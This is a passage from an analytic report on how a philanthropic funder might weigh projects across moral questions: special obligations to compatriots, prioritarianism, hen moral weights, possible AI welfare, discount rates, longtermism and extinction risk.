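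Vaccines and food aid need far more money than donors now give, which weakens the related argument that a new funder should do something different because others already pay for them. In the countries where the International Rescue Committee runs nutrition programmes, at least 20 million children a year suffer from severe wasting, and after recent aid cuts the organisation can treat only 600,000 of them.

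AI may make the ordinary spending more valuable. AlphaFold revealed the structure of a malaria protein, but children get no protection until someone tests, manufactures and delivers a vaccine. If AI produces a larger number of promising candidates, funders can achieve more by paying for those later steps. AI can also improve decisions about what to fund. India's agency for judging which treatments are worth their cost managed only 30 assessments in four years, for 1.4 billion people, because it had too few analysts. According to the country partnerships post, AI could raise that number substantially at no extra cost.

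Paying for results also means a funder doesn't have to decide beforehand whether AI is the best tool. If a funder promises to buy a better malaria vaccine, the companies competing for the money will use AI wherever it helps them.

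## Whose welfare counts, and for how much

The comparisons so far use a moral weight of 1 for every person, regardless of where they live or how well off they are, and leave out the hens. Many people would reject at least one of these choices. A foundation's trustees may feel they owe more to their own country or to the very poor, and an animal charity would want HENS in the ranking. These disputes are hard even when future people are set aside.

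### Compatriots or everyone

By late 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, about a twentieth of its share of Concorde's development costs. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. The principle applies regardless of distance, so a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as one ten yards away. Singer accepted that people may know better what their neighbours need, but he thought relief workers could by then direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as to someone on the donor's own street.

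His argument counts against grants like those of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund. In October 2026 the fund awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 American states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. The nonprofits provide community services, arts and local news, and can spend the money as they like while exploring what AI could do for them. One in North Carolina had already used AI in its office work to help rural schools triple the number of pupils getting mental health care. Another plans to make a jazz archive searchable.

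The same money would probably do far more for health elsewhere. The Center for Global Development cites an estimate by Jessica Ochalek that a dollar can buy up to 200 times more health in one country than in another. That figure compares the two extremes and comes from a preprint that the Center funded. But a large gap is easy to believe, because governments in low-income countries spend $17 per person per year on health, while an essential package of care would cost an estimated $79, which leaves many cheap treatments unfunded. At Ochalek's median of $200 per healthy year in those countries, $50 million would add 250,000 healthy years. An impartial funder who preferred the American grants would have to believe that each nonprofit's share does as much good as adding about 1,500 healthy years.

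Most people think they owe more to some people than to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* sets out one argument for this view, by Samuel Scheffler. Part of valuing a friendship for its own sake is seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs don't. So if we have good reason to value our friendships, we have good reason to accept special obligations to our friends. It is less clear that this argument extends to 340 million fellow citizens, nearly all of whom will never meet. The entry gives the example of neighbours who start a reading group and declare everyone in the area a member. Even if the group is well worth joining, a neighbour who stays at home hasn't failed in any duty.

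David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots*, notes that anyone who believes in both global and special duties has to specify which attachments create special duties and how strong those duties are compared with global ones. Specifying their strength is the harder task here. To choose a programme at home over one that produces 200 times as much health abroad, a funder would have to count a compatriot's healthy year at least 200 times as much as a foreigner's.

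A defender of special obligations can reject multipliers and hold that we owe something extra to people close to us without owing strangers any less. A mother who pays for her son's music lessons still owes the same to famine relief. This works only if the duty to strangers has a limit, since a dollar spent on music lessons can't also buy food for a refugee. If there is a limit, a foundation could reserve a fixed share of its budget for its own country and spend the rest impartially. The People-First AI Fund is about 5% of the $1 billion that its parent foundation expected to invest over a year.

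Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in 1988 that duties to compatriots are general duties that we have divided up among ourselves. If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to save one drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, states look after their own citizens because everyone is better protected if each person has a particular protector. But a person who has no protector, or has one that can't do the job, becomes everyone's responsibility.

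This is an appealing explanation of why governments should put their own citizens first, but it gives a private foundation much less reason to favour Americans. Americans have a government with the means to look after them, while a government that can spend only $17 per person on health cannot do the job Goodin assigns it. American taxpayers have another claim on the OpenAI Foundation, because they forgo tax on a charity's income. But OpenAI has promised for years that its technology will benefit all of humanity, and promises are among the clearest sources of special obligations. The foundation can reasonably spend something extra at home, but spending most of its money there would be hard to justify.

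### Equal shares for every country

O'Keefe's preference for global public goods when budgets are small makes sense for a sum like the People-First AI Fund's $50 million. If that $50 million were divided among all countries by population, Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get about $60, too little to cover the administrative costs of giving it. If Ransohoff's $37 billion a year were divided the same way, Tuvalu would get about $45,000 a year and India about $6.6 billion, enough for India to run large programmes of its own.

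In *AI Benefits Post 4*, O'Keefe also considers letting each benefactor look after its own nation, and expects very unequal results unless every nation has a benefactor. This inequality now looks like a serious problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American.

Equal shares of money would not produce equal benefits. If Ochalek is right, the same spending per person could buy up to 200 times more health in one country than in another. A funder could instead try to give each country the same amount of health, but most of the money would go to the countries where improving health costs the most. Some readers suggested that O'Keefe group people by income instead of nationality. He suspects that nationality is an unusually good guide to income, access to markets and healthcare, and the rule of law, but he is open to changing his mind.

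### Extra weight for the worst off

Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and prefer the larger total. They already have a reason to give money to poor people, because logarithmic utility means that an extra dollar does more for someone who has few. Prioritarians go a step further and count the same gain in welfare for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, credit the philosopher Derek Parfit with separating the two ideas. Money becomes less useful to a person as they get richer, and on the prioritarian view welfare itself also becomes less morally important as they become better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives these formulas:

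**utilitarian value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ**

**prioritarian value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)**

Here w₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, and g is any function that keeps rising but gets less and less steep, such as a square root.

Take a farmer on $1,000 a year and an accountant on $64,000, and measure their welfare by how many times their income has doubled from $250. The farmer is at 2 and the accountant at 8. Doubling either income adds one unit of welfare, so a utilitarian sees the two gains as equally good. A prioritarian who uses square roots gets:

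- Farmer: √3 − √2 = 0.32
- Accountant: √9 − √8 = 0.17

The farmer's gain now counts for nearly twice as much, and for very small gains the ratio is exactly two. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar was already worth 64 times as much to the farmer as to the accountant, and with priority it counts for 128 times as much. The factor of two depends on the income at which we set welfare to zero. If we set it at $500 instead of $250, the factor would be about 2.6.

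Doubling the weight on the farmers' gains would put FORECASTS ahead of DEMENTIA DATA if the dementia patients are about as well off as the accountant. FORECASTS would rise from about 5,700 healthy-year equivalents to 11,500, compared with 10,000 for DEMENTIA DATA. Prioritarians usually look at welfare over a whole life, which would favour FORECASTS further, since most people who develop dementia have already lived a long time. But a cheap treatment might eventually reach many poor patients, whose gains would also deserve extra weight.

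A funder who promises to put the worst off first still has to decide how much priority to give them. Parfit illustrated the problem with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagined having two children, one healthy and one seriously ill. In the city, where the ill child can get treatment, the healthy child's welfare would be 20 and the ill child's 10. In the suburbs, the healthy child's would be 25 and the ill child's 9.

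| Rule | City | Suburbs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 30 | 34 | Suburbs |
| Add up the square roots | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburbs |
| Add up −1 ÷ welfare | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
| Total welfare minus 0.8 × the gap | 22 | 21.2 | City |

The second and third rules are both prioritarian, but they disagree. At the extreme, a funder could give the worst off absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that makes this hard to accept. If many people have the same serious disease and one of them also gets headaches, that person is the worst off, so the funder would rather stop those headaches from getting slightly worse than cure everyone else.

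The last rule in the table is egalitarian. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, so they subtract something for the gap. Parfit's best-known objection is that they must then see some good in levelling down. If the healthy child in the city fell from 20 to 10, the gap would disappear. The score would drop from 22 to 20, so this egalitarian would still call the change bad overall. But they would have to call it better in one respect, even though neither child had gained anything. Some egalitarians accept this, because they think fairness matters even when it makes nobody better off.

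An egalitarian choosing which of two villages to help may also need to know how people unaffected by the choice are doing, while a prioritarian can ignore them. Parfit found it absurd that research on the ancient Egyptians could matter to a decision today.

Utilitarians also have a good objection to giving priority to the worse off. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that leaves her at a welfare level of 9.5 for certain, or one with an equal chance of leaving her at 4 or 16. The second is better for her on average, at 10. A prioritarian who averages the square roots of the welfare levels gets 3.08 for the first treatment and 3 for the second, and so would choose the one that is worse for her on average, even though no one else is affected. The prioritarian can answer that if the gamble fails, someone will really be at 4, and that this outcome deserves extra weight. But this answer is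 more natural when comparing two people than when comparing two possible futures for one person.

### How much a hen counts

HENS would spare 5 million hens bad conditions for a year. To put this in healthy years, we need to know how much better the hens' lives would become and how much a hen's welfare counts against a person's. Suppose that better conditions are worth 0.2 of a hen-year, meaning a fifth of the difference between a neutral year and the best year a hen could have. Then:

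5,000,000 hens × 0.5 chance of success × 0.8 additionality × 0.2 = 400,000 hen-years

Multiplying this by a hen's moral weight gives the equivalent number of healthy human years. HENS ranks above FORECASTS if the weight is above about 0.014, and above DEMENTIA DATA if it is above 0.025. Someone who thinks a good year for 40 hens matters as much as a healthy year for one person would therefore rank HENS and DEMENTIA DATA equally.

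Rethink Priorities made the most detailed attempt to estimate such weights, publishing figures for 11 farmed species in 2023. It estimated each animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst the animal can feel at any one time, as a fraction of the human range. It assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, a view called hedonism, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them.

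Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. An animal might need them to learn, compare its options or feel motivated to act. The researchers then searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that might go with richer experience, such as caring for young or the ability to drop a habit that no longer earns a reward. They combined the findings in several models, some of which also used data on the animals' brains, and ran many random simulations to get a range of results. Finally, they adjusted for the chance that the animal feels anything and for the possibility that some species experience more moments per second than we do.

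| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
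| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

At the median weight for chickens, HENS yields about 133,000 healthy-year equivalents. That is 13 times as much as DEMENTIA DATA and about the same as the best estimate for spending $10 million on vaccination incentives. At the 5th-percentile weight, it yields 800, less than either FORECASTS or DEMENTIA DATA.

The weight of 0.332 compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer than chickens. Lifespan matters when choosing which life to save, but HENS improves a year of a hen's life, which we can compare directly with a year of a person's.

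### Objections to the hen's weight

Brobin (2026) objects in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that the scoring is too crude. Most traits count only as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos can both score as social, although bonobos surely have much richer social lives. A longer list with thousands of narrow skills would probably favour cleverer animals. Species that few scientists have studied may also score low just because nobody has looked for the traits.

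Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of this in a reply to Brobin. He called the models toy models that no one should trust on their own, and pointed out that the corrections would raise some scores and lower others. More research would raise the scores of fish, for example, while a finer scale for each trait would lower some animals' scores. His case rests more on a prior argument that if welfare depends only on how intense experiences are, our talent for language or mathematics gives little reason to think that a broken leg hurts us vastly more than it hurts a hen. He concludes that anyone who believes in a large difference should have to justify it.

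That is a reasonable starting point, but it does much of the work that readers may credit to the data. A sceptic could start from brain size instead and demand evidence that small brains can produce intense feelings. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's essay, tried a formula that covers both positions:

**moral weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)ᵏ**

Grilo found that the project's later estimates fit a k of about 0.19. A hen has roughly 220 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. If k is 1, so that weight is proportional to neurons, the hen's weight is 0.0026 and HENS yields about 1,000 healthy-year equivalents. If k is 0.5, the weight is 0.05 and HENS yields 20,000, twice as many as DEMENTIA DATA. HENS yields more than DEMENTIA DATA as long as k is below about 0.62. Brobin is as doubtful about counting neurons as about counting traits, because many neurons have nothing to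 do with feeling.

Someone who rejects hedonism may think that friendship, knowledge and achievement matter too, and hens have less of these. Rethink Priorities argues that this could reduce an animal's weight by about two-thirds but not by much more, since pleasure and pain are very important on most other views as well. It also accepts a discount of 25% to 50% for the possibility that scientists tend to report the traits animals have rather than those they lack. If both reductions are applied in full, the weight is about 0.055 and HENS still yields 22,000. The median has to fall by more than 92% to bring HENS level with DEMENTIA DATA.

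A larger discount is easier to defend on moral grounds than on scientific ones. Some people believe that a person's suffering matters more than equally intense suffering in a hen. The best argument for this is that humans share a life with one another that they do not share with hens, which resembles the argument for favouring compatriots. Rethink Priorities considers such a ranking very hard to defend. Even if the argument succeeds in showing that we owe more to people, it does not settle how little we may do for hens. Goodin was writing about refugees, but his reasoning about people without a protector also seems to apply with particular force to farmed animals, because no state has hens as citizens and the firms responsible for them profit from keeping them cheaply.

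Others reject the weights because of what they imply. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that the same assumptions would make our effects on microorganisms far more important than our effects on people, farmed animals or plants. Its author understands Fischer to think that the method doesn't apply to silkworms or anything as simple. Such a limit is sensible, but it can't come from the method itself. Hens are a much easier case. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting their chance of being sentient below 30%.

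The width of the ranges matters more for shrimp than for chickens. The formula for comparing projects uses averages, and a small chance of a very high weight can pull an average far above the median. The average and median are probably close for chickens. But the shrimp estimate has a median of 0.031 and a 95th percentile above 1, so a funder who used the average could value shrimp several times as highly as one who used the median.

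Hens are also a problem for prioritarians, who give priority to the worst off. If a hen's lifetime welfare is far below that of even the poorest person, prioritarians would have to put hens first almost everywhere. They could avoid this by asking how well each individual is doing for a member of its species, but then a miserable hen and a miserable person might get the same priority, which many people would also reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves animals out of its account of prioritarianism and calls including them an important task for future research.

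### AI systems as beneficiaries

AI systems may also come to have welfare. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, though they do not claim that any existing system is. A conscious system might be able to suffer. A robustly agentic one would have something like beliefs, plans and goals of its own, and some philosophers think this could give it interests even if it felt nothing.

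Researchers can look for signs of consciousness in how a system works. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features from the leading scientific theories of consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information with the rest of the system. They found no strong candidates for consciousness at the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. If consciousness depends on being alive, as some scientists and philosophers believe, a computer could have all of these features without being conscious.

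What an AI system says about its own feelings is poor evidence that it has them. A language model may describe pain because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, whereas a hen limping on an injured leg isn't copying what she has read. To find better evidence, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2025). The best model correctly detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, but a system could pass this test without feeling anything.

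Giving AI systems a moral weight would be harder still, because nobody knows how to count them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has welfare, that its weight would be 0.1 if it did, and that 10 million copies are running at once. If each copy is a separate beneficiary, their welfare over a year counts for as much as that of 10,000 people. If all the copies together are one beneficiary, it counts for a thousandth of one person's. These answers differ by a factor of 10 million, whereas the 5th and 95th percentiles for chickens differ by a factor of about 435. A funder also wouldn't know which changes to fund. We know that hens suffer from injuries and overcrowding, but a change meant to help a language model might do nothing for it or make it worse off.

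Ranking a project for AI systems against HENS or FORECASTS would therefore make little sense today. A funder could pay for better tests and research on what such systems would want, if they want anything. Long, Sebo and colleagues ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Some precautions are cheap, and Anthropic took two in 2025. It gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up each model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

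Going much further would create risks. Companies could design products that appear to suffer to keep customers attached to them, and money that could have helped farmers, patients or hens could be spent on systems that feel nothing.

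## Weighing gains now against gains in the long term

The comparisons so far have kept the time weight in the formula at 1, so a healthy year 15 years from now counts the same as one this year. They have also left out OUTBREAKS, because most of the people it might protect do not exist yet. Most economists give later gains less weight than earlier ones, and the size of that discount can determine whether FORECASTS or DEMENTIA DATA ranks higher. The value of OUTBREAKS depends far more on whether people who may never be born count at all.

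### The Ramsey rule

The usual formula for the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a later gain counts for less, goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**discount rate = pure time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × growth)**

Pure time preference is the rate at which we discount welfare just because it comes later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, someone who becomes 1% richer gets 1% less welfare from the next dollar, as with the logarithmic utility we used for the farmers. If it is 2, they get about 2% less.

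For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting for their views on each term, and 185 gave figures. The median answers were 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 for the elasticity and 1.6% for growth. These give a rate of 0.5 + (1 × 1.6) = 2.1%, close to the median recommendation of 2%. But few of the experts simply applied the rule. Putting each expert's own three answers into the formula gives an average rate of 3.48%, while the average recommendation was 2.27%. Many lowered the rate to account for things the rule leaves out, such as uncertainty about growth.

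Small differences in the discount rate matter a great deal over long periods. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of about 1.4%, while his critic William Nordhaus preferred 4.5%. Climate damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

Many philosophers reject pure time preference because when a person is born seems as irrelevant to the importance of their suffering as how far away they live. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes a rate of zero as an almost universal consensus among moral philosophers. Ramsey thought any other rate was ethically indefensible. At a pure time preference of only 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now.

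Some economists keep the term for pure time preference because people really are impatient, and they think a government should respect its citizens' preferences as markets reveal them. This argument works better for a person's own savings than for effects on people who have no say in today's markets. Others worry that a rate of zero would demand too much of people alive now. If every generation counts equally and there is no end to them, almost any sacrifice today that makes all later generations slightly better off is worth making, so people might have to save most of their income. A third reason, similar to the case for favouring compatriots, is that we may owe more to our children than to people 20 generations away. But that would justify giving people less weight as their relationship to us becomes more distant, not reducing their weight by the same percentage every year for ever.

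In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, 38% of experts put pure time preference between 0 and 0.1%, but the average was 1.1%. Some of the same researchers later surveyed philosophers who work on discounting. The University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action* reports that 91% were comfortable with an overall rate of 2%, but only 29 philosophers took part and almost half gave no rate. Accepting 2% also doesn't commit anyone to pure time preference, because growth could account for the whole rate.

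### Fast growth, and why health is different

AI could make the growth term much larger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years. With an elasticity of 1 and no pure time preference, the discount rate would be 10%. After 15 years, people would be about four times as rich, and an extra dollar would do 24% as much good as it does today. At 2% growth, it would do 74% as much.

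A benefactor comparing gifts now with gifts later should use the income growth rate of the people who would receive the money. If AI makes Americans four times richer but leaves a farmer on $1,000 a year, $10 will help that farmer just as much in 15 years as it does now.

Nobody knows whether such growth will happen, and this uncertainty lowers the discount rate. Suppose there is an even chance of 10% growth and of none. Average growth is 5%, but after 15 years a dollar does either 24% or 100% as much good as it does today. The average is 62%, which corresponds to a discount rate of only about 3.2% a year. Money does the most good in the future where people stay poor, so that possibility deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests.

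None of this is a reason to count a later healthy year for less, since being rich doesn't make dementia easier to live with. In Jones's model, the monetary value of a year of life rises as people get richer. If it rises in step with income at 2% a year, a healthy year worth $100,000 now will be worth about $135,000 in 15 years, and discounting that sum at 2% brings it back to $100,000. A benefactor who counts healthy years directly can skip both adjustments and apply only pure time preference. The Global Burden of Disease study, the source of the disability weights discussed earlier, used to discount healthy years at 3% but stopped in its 2010 edition.

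The choice of rate has a large effect on DEMENTIA DATA:

| Discount rate | Possible reason for it | DEMENTIA DATA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No pure time preference | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | The median expert's pure time preference | 9,300 |
| 3% | A common rate in older health studies | 6,400 |
| 5% | Health treated like income, with fairly fast growth | 4,800 |
| 10% | Health treated like income, with very fast growth | 2,400 |

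FORECASTS stays at about 5,700 because its gains come in the first year. The two projects are equal at a discount rate of about 3.8%. Someone who discounts health only for pure time preference would therefore prefer FORECASTS only if their rate were more than three times the experts' average.

Fast progress in AI is a different reason to doubt the value of DEMENTIA DATA. If each year brings a 5% chance that someone else finds an equally good treatment, the chance that the dataset is still needed after 15 years is only 46%, and the project's expected benefit falls to about 4,600 healthy years. This is a question of fact and belongs under additionality, although it lowers the total in the same way as discounting. A benefactor who also includes it in the discount rate counts it twice.

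### People who do not exist yet

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among their most important features. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around us. By his more cautious figures, each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He therefore concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

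Greaves and MacAskill defend what they call strong longtermism, on which the far future is the most important consideration in our weightiest decisions. For them the far future begins about 100 years from now. They compare projects that protect it with one of the best ways to save lives today, insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. How many lives $100 can save in the far future depends on how many people they expect to live:

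| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last column covers the case where humanity never leaves the Earth and dies out after about a million years, like a typical mammal species. In that case only AI safety beats bed nets, and its figure has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates like these.

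We can now put a value on OUTBREAKS, which cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million:

- Counting only living people: 8 billion people × 40 remaining years × 0.00000001 = 3,200 life-years
- Counting future people too, if the future holds 100 trillion life-years: 100 trillion × 0.00000001 = 1,000,000 life-years

OUTBREAKS ranks below FORECASTS on the first figure, but on the second it ranks far above every other project considered so far, including vaccination incentives at 80,000 to 130,000. A future of 100 trillion life-years is modest by longtermists' standards, since a population of 10 billion would live that many in 10,000 years.

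Valuing future life-years less simply because they come later (pure time preference) would remove most of this advantage. At a rate of 1% a year, even an endless future with 10 billion people alive at any time contains only 1 trillion discounted life-years, and OUTBREAKS is worth 10,000 discounted life-years. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails at even a modest rate of pure time preference.

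The assumed cut in risk matters just as much. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic estimate implies that $10 million would cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 55 billion. At that rate, OUTBREAKS would save only about 1,800 life-years, even with all future people included. They call their estimate very conservative because it covers health systems in general rather than work aimed at the worst pandemics. A well-designed detection system could plausibly do much better, but OUTBREAKS is assumed to do about 550 times better, and a real benefactor would want that difference explained.

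### Whether failing to create people harms anyone

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but not bad for people who never existed. This matches how most of us think about having children. A couple who decide against a third child have not wronged the child they didn't have, however happy its life would have been. A benefactor who holds this view should value OUTBREAKS at about 3,200 life-years.

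The view has a problem when our choices affect which people will exist. A climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive will be entirely different from those who would have lived without it. If we burn more coal, the people who later suffer from the heat would never have been born had we burned less, so as long as their lives are worth living, burning the coal has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

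Some defenders respond with a wider version of the view, which lets us compare how well off people are in two possible futures if the populations are about the same size, even if the individuals are different. This gives the right answer about coal without implying that extinction is worse. Greaves and MacAskill use the same reasoning to extend their case to people who don't mind whether future generations exist. Some AI catastrophes would leave a huge population living badly, perhaps under a dictator whose AI police made rebellion impossible. Preventing these catastrophes would improve the lives of people who were going to exist anyway.

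Defenders of the person-affecting view also have to explain why it would be wrong to create a child who would live in constant agony. If a terrible life can count against creating someone, it is hard to see why a wonderful life should not count in favour. Many people still believe that only the terrible life counts, and philosophers have not found a principle to justify this that everyone accepts.

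A benefactor could also give future people less weight than present people. OUTBREAKS matches FORECASTS if a future life-year counts for about 0.25% of a present one, and matches the upper estimate for vaccination incentives at about 13%. Choosing this weight is separate from being uncertain whether longtermism is right at all, which this report discusses later with other conflicts between moral views.

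### Tiny probabilities

There is a 99.999999% chance that OUTBREAKS makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a starker choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die for nothing. Philosophers call a willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism".

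Refusing such gambles is awkward too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. Swapping a certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99.9% chance of saving a million looks sensible, and so does the next swap. Someone who accepts every swap eventually holds a minuscule chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, they have to refuse a slightly lower chance of success at some point, however much larger the next prize is.

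People act on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, a tenth of the change in OUTBREAKS, though they suspect that this isn't why people wear one on short trips. Society as a whole also has a larger chance of making a difference than any single donor. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would be strange if a thousand donors were right to fund a programme together but each was wrong to pay a share. This is a good defence of OUTBREAKS if the 1 in 100 million figure is roughly correct, but no experiment can distinguish it from 1 in 10 billion, which would make the project worth 100 times less.

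### Cluelessness about distant effects

A second objection is that we have no idea what our actions will do in the long run. Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of this problem in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*. Stopping to help someone cross the road may change when they get home and therefore which children are born, with vast consequences centuries later. But we have no more reason to expect good consequences than bad ones, so we can treat them as cancelling out. In harder cases, we have reasons to expect both good and bad consequences and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, for example, which could speed up innovation or add to pressure on resources.

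Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) argues that uncertainty about long-term effects may leave us unable to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children in rich countries. This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that we cannot settle on one probability for these effects and have to consider a range. The second is that one option is better than another only if it is better on every probability in that range.

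OUTBREAKS has the same difficulty. A public detection system might stop an epidemic, or it might show an attacker which kinds of pathogen escape notice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think that careful work on a risk is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also discuss people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because nobody had yet thought of the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill say that we can still act rationally on the possibilities we know about. That is true, but the example also shows that a reasonable plan for the far future can do great harm to people alive at the time.

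Cluelessness does not favour FORECASTS over OUTBREAKS, since making farmers richer also changes the distant future in ways nobody can predict. But a benefactor can prefer projects that would be worth funding even if the long-term argument failed. Early detection could help against ordinary pandemics, a benefit that the figure of 1 in 100 million leaves out. If OUTBREAKS also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a pandemic that would destroy 100 million healthy years of life, it would gain another 10,000 expected healthy years and match DEMENTIA DATA without counting future people.

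### When the risk never goes away

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts much of the longtermists' framework but thinks they overestimate how long humanity will last. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that preventing extinction this century achieves less if extinction is likely in the next one. If the risk is the same every century:

**expected number of centuries, if we survive this one = 1 ÷ risk per century**

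At a risk of 20% per century, survivors can expect five centuries, including the present one, so eliminating this century's risk would be worth 0.2 × 5, or one century. At a risk of 1%, it would be worth 0.01 × 100, which is also one century. In this model, the value of eliminating the risk doesn't depend on its size, because a higher risk also means a shorter expected future. People who think humanity is in great danger nevertheless tend to think reducing the danger is especially important.

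If 10 billion people live in each century, a century contains 1 trillion life-years, and OUTBREAKS is worth:

| Risk per century, for ever | Expected centuries | OUTBREAKS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 60,000 |

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at 1 in 6 over the next century. If the risk of extinction alone were that high in every century, OUTBREAKS would do about as much good as the same money in low-income health budgets, and less than vaccination incentives.

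Longtermists usually reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period. Ord, for example, does not expect the risk to stay at 1 in 6. If humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI and engineered pathogens, it may learn to control them, and settlements on other planets would make it hard for any one disaster to kill everyone. If the risk fell to 0.1% after this century, OUTBREAKS would be worth about 10 million life-years, however high the risk is now. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect such a fall, which would have to be steep, happen soon and last for a very long time. If he is right, OUTBREAKS still comes out ahead of FORECASTS at every risk in the table, but it is harder to defend the claim that preventing extinction is vastly better than anything else a donor could fund.

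### Surviving or flourishing

Avoiding extinction is only one way to improve the far future. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill separates surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction, from flourishing, which means making the future better if we do survive. In his model:

**expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive**

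The second factor is a share of the best future we could feasibly achieve. In MacAskill's example, which he says is close to his own view, we have an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk to survival.

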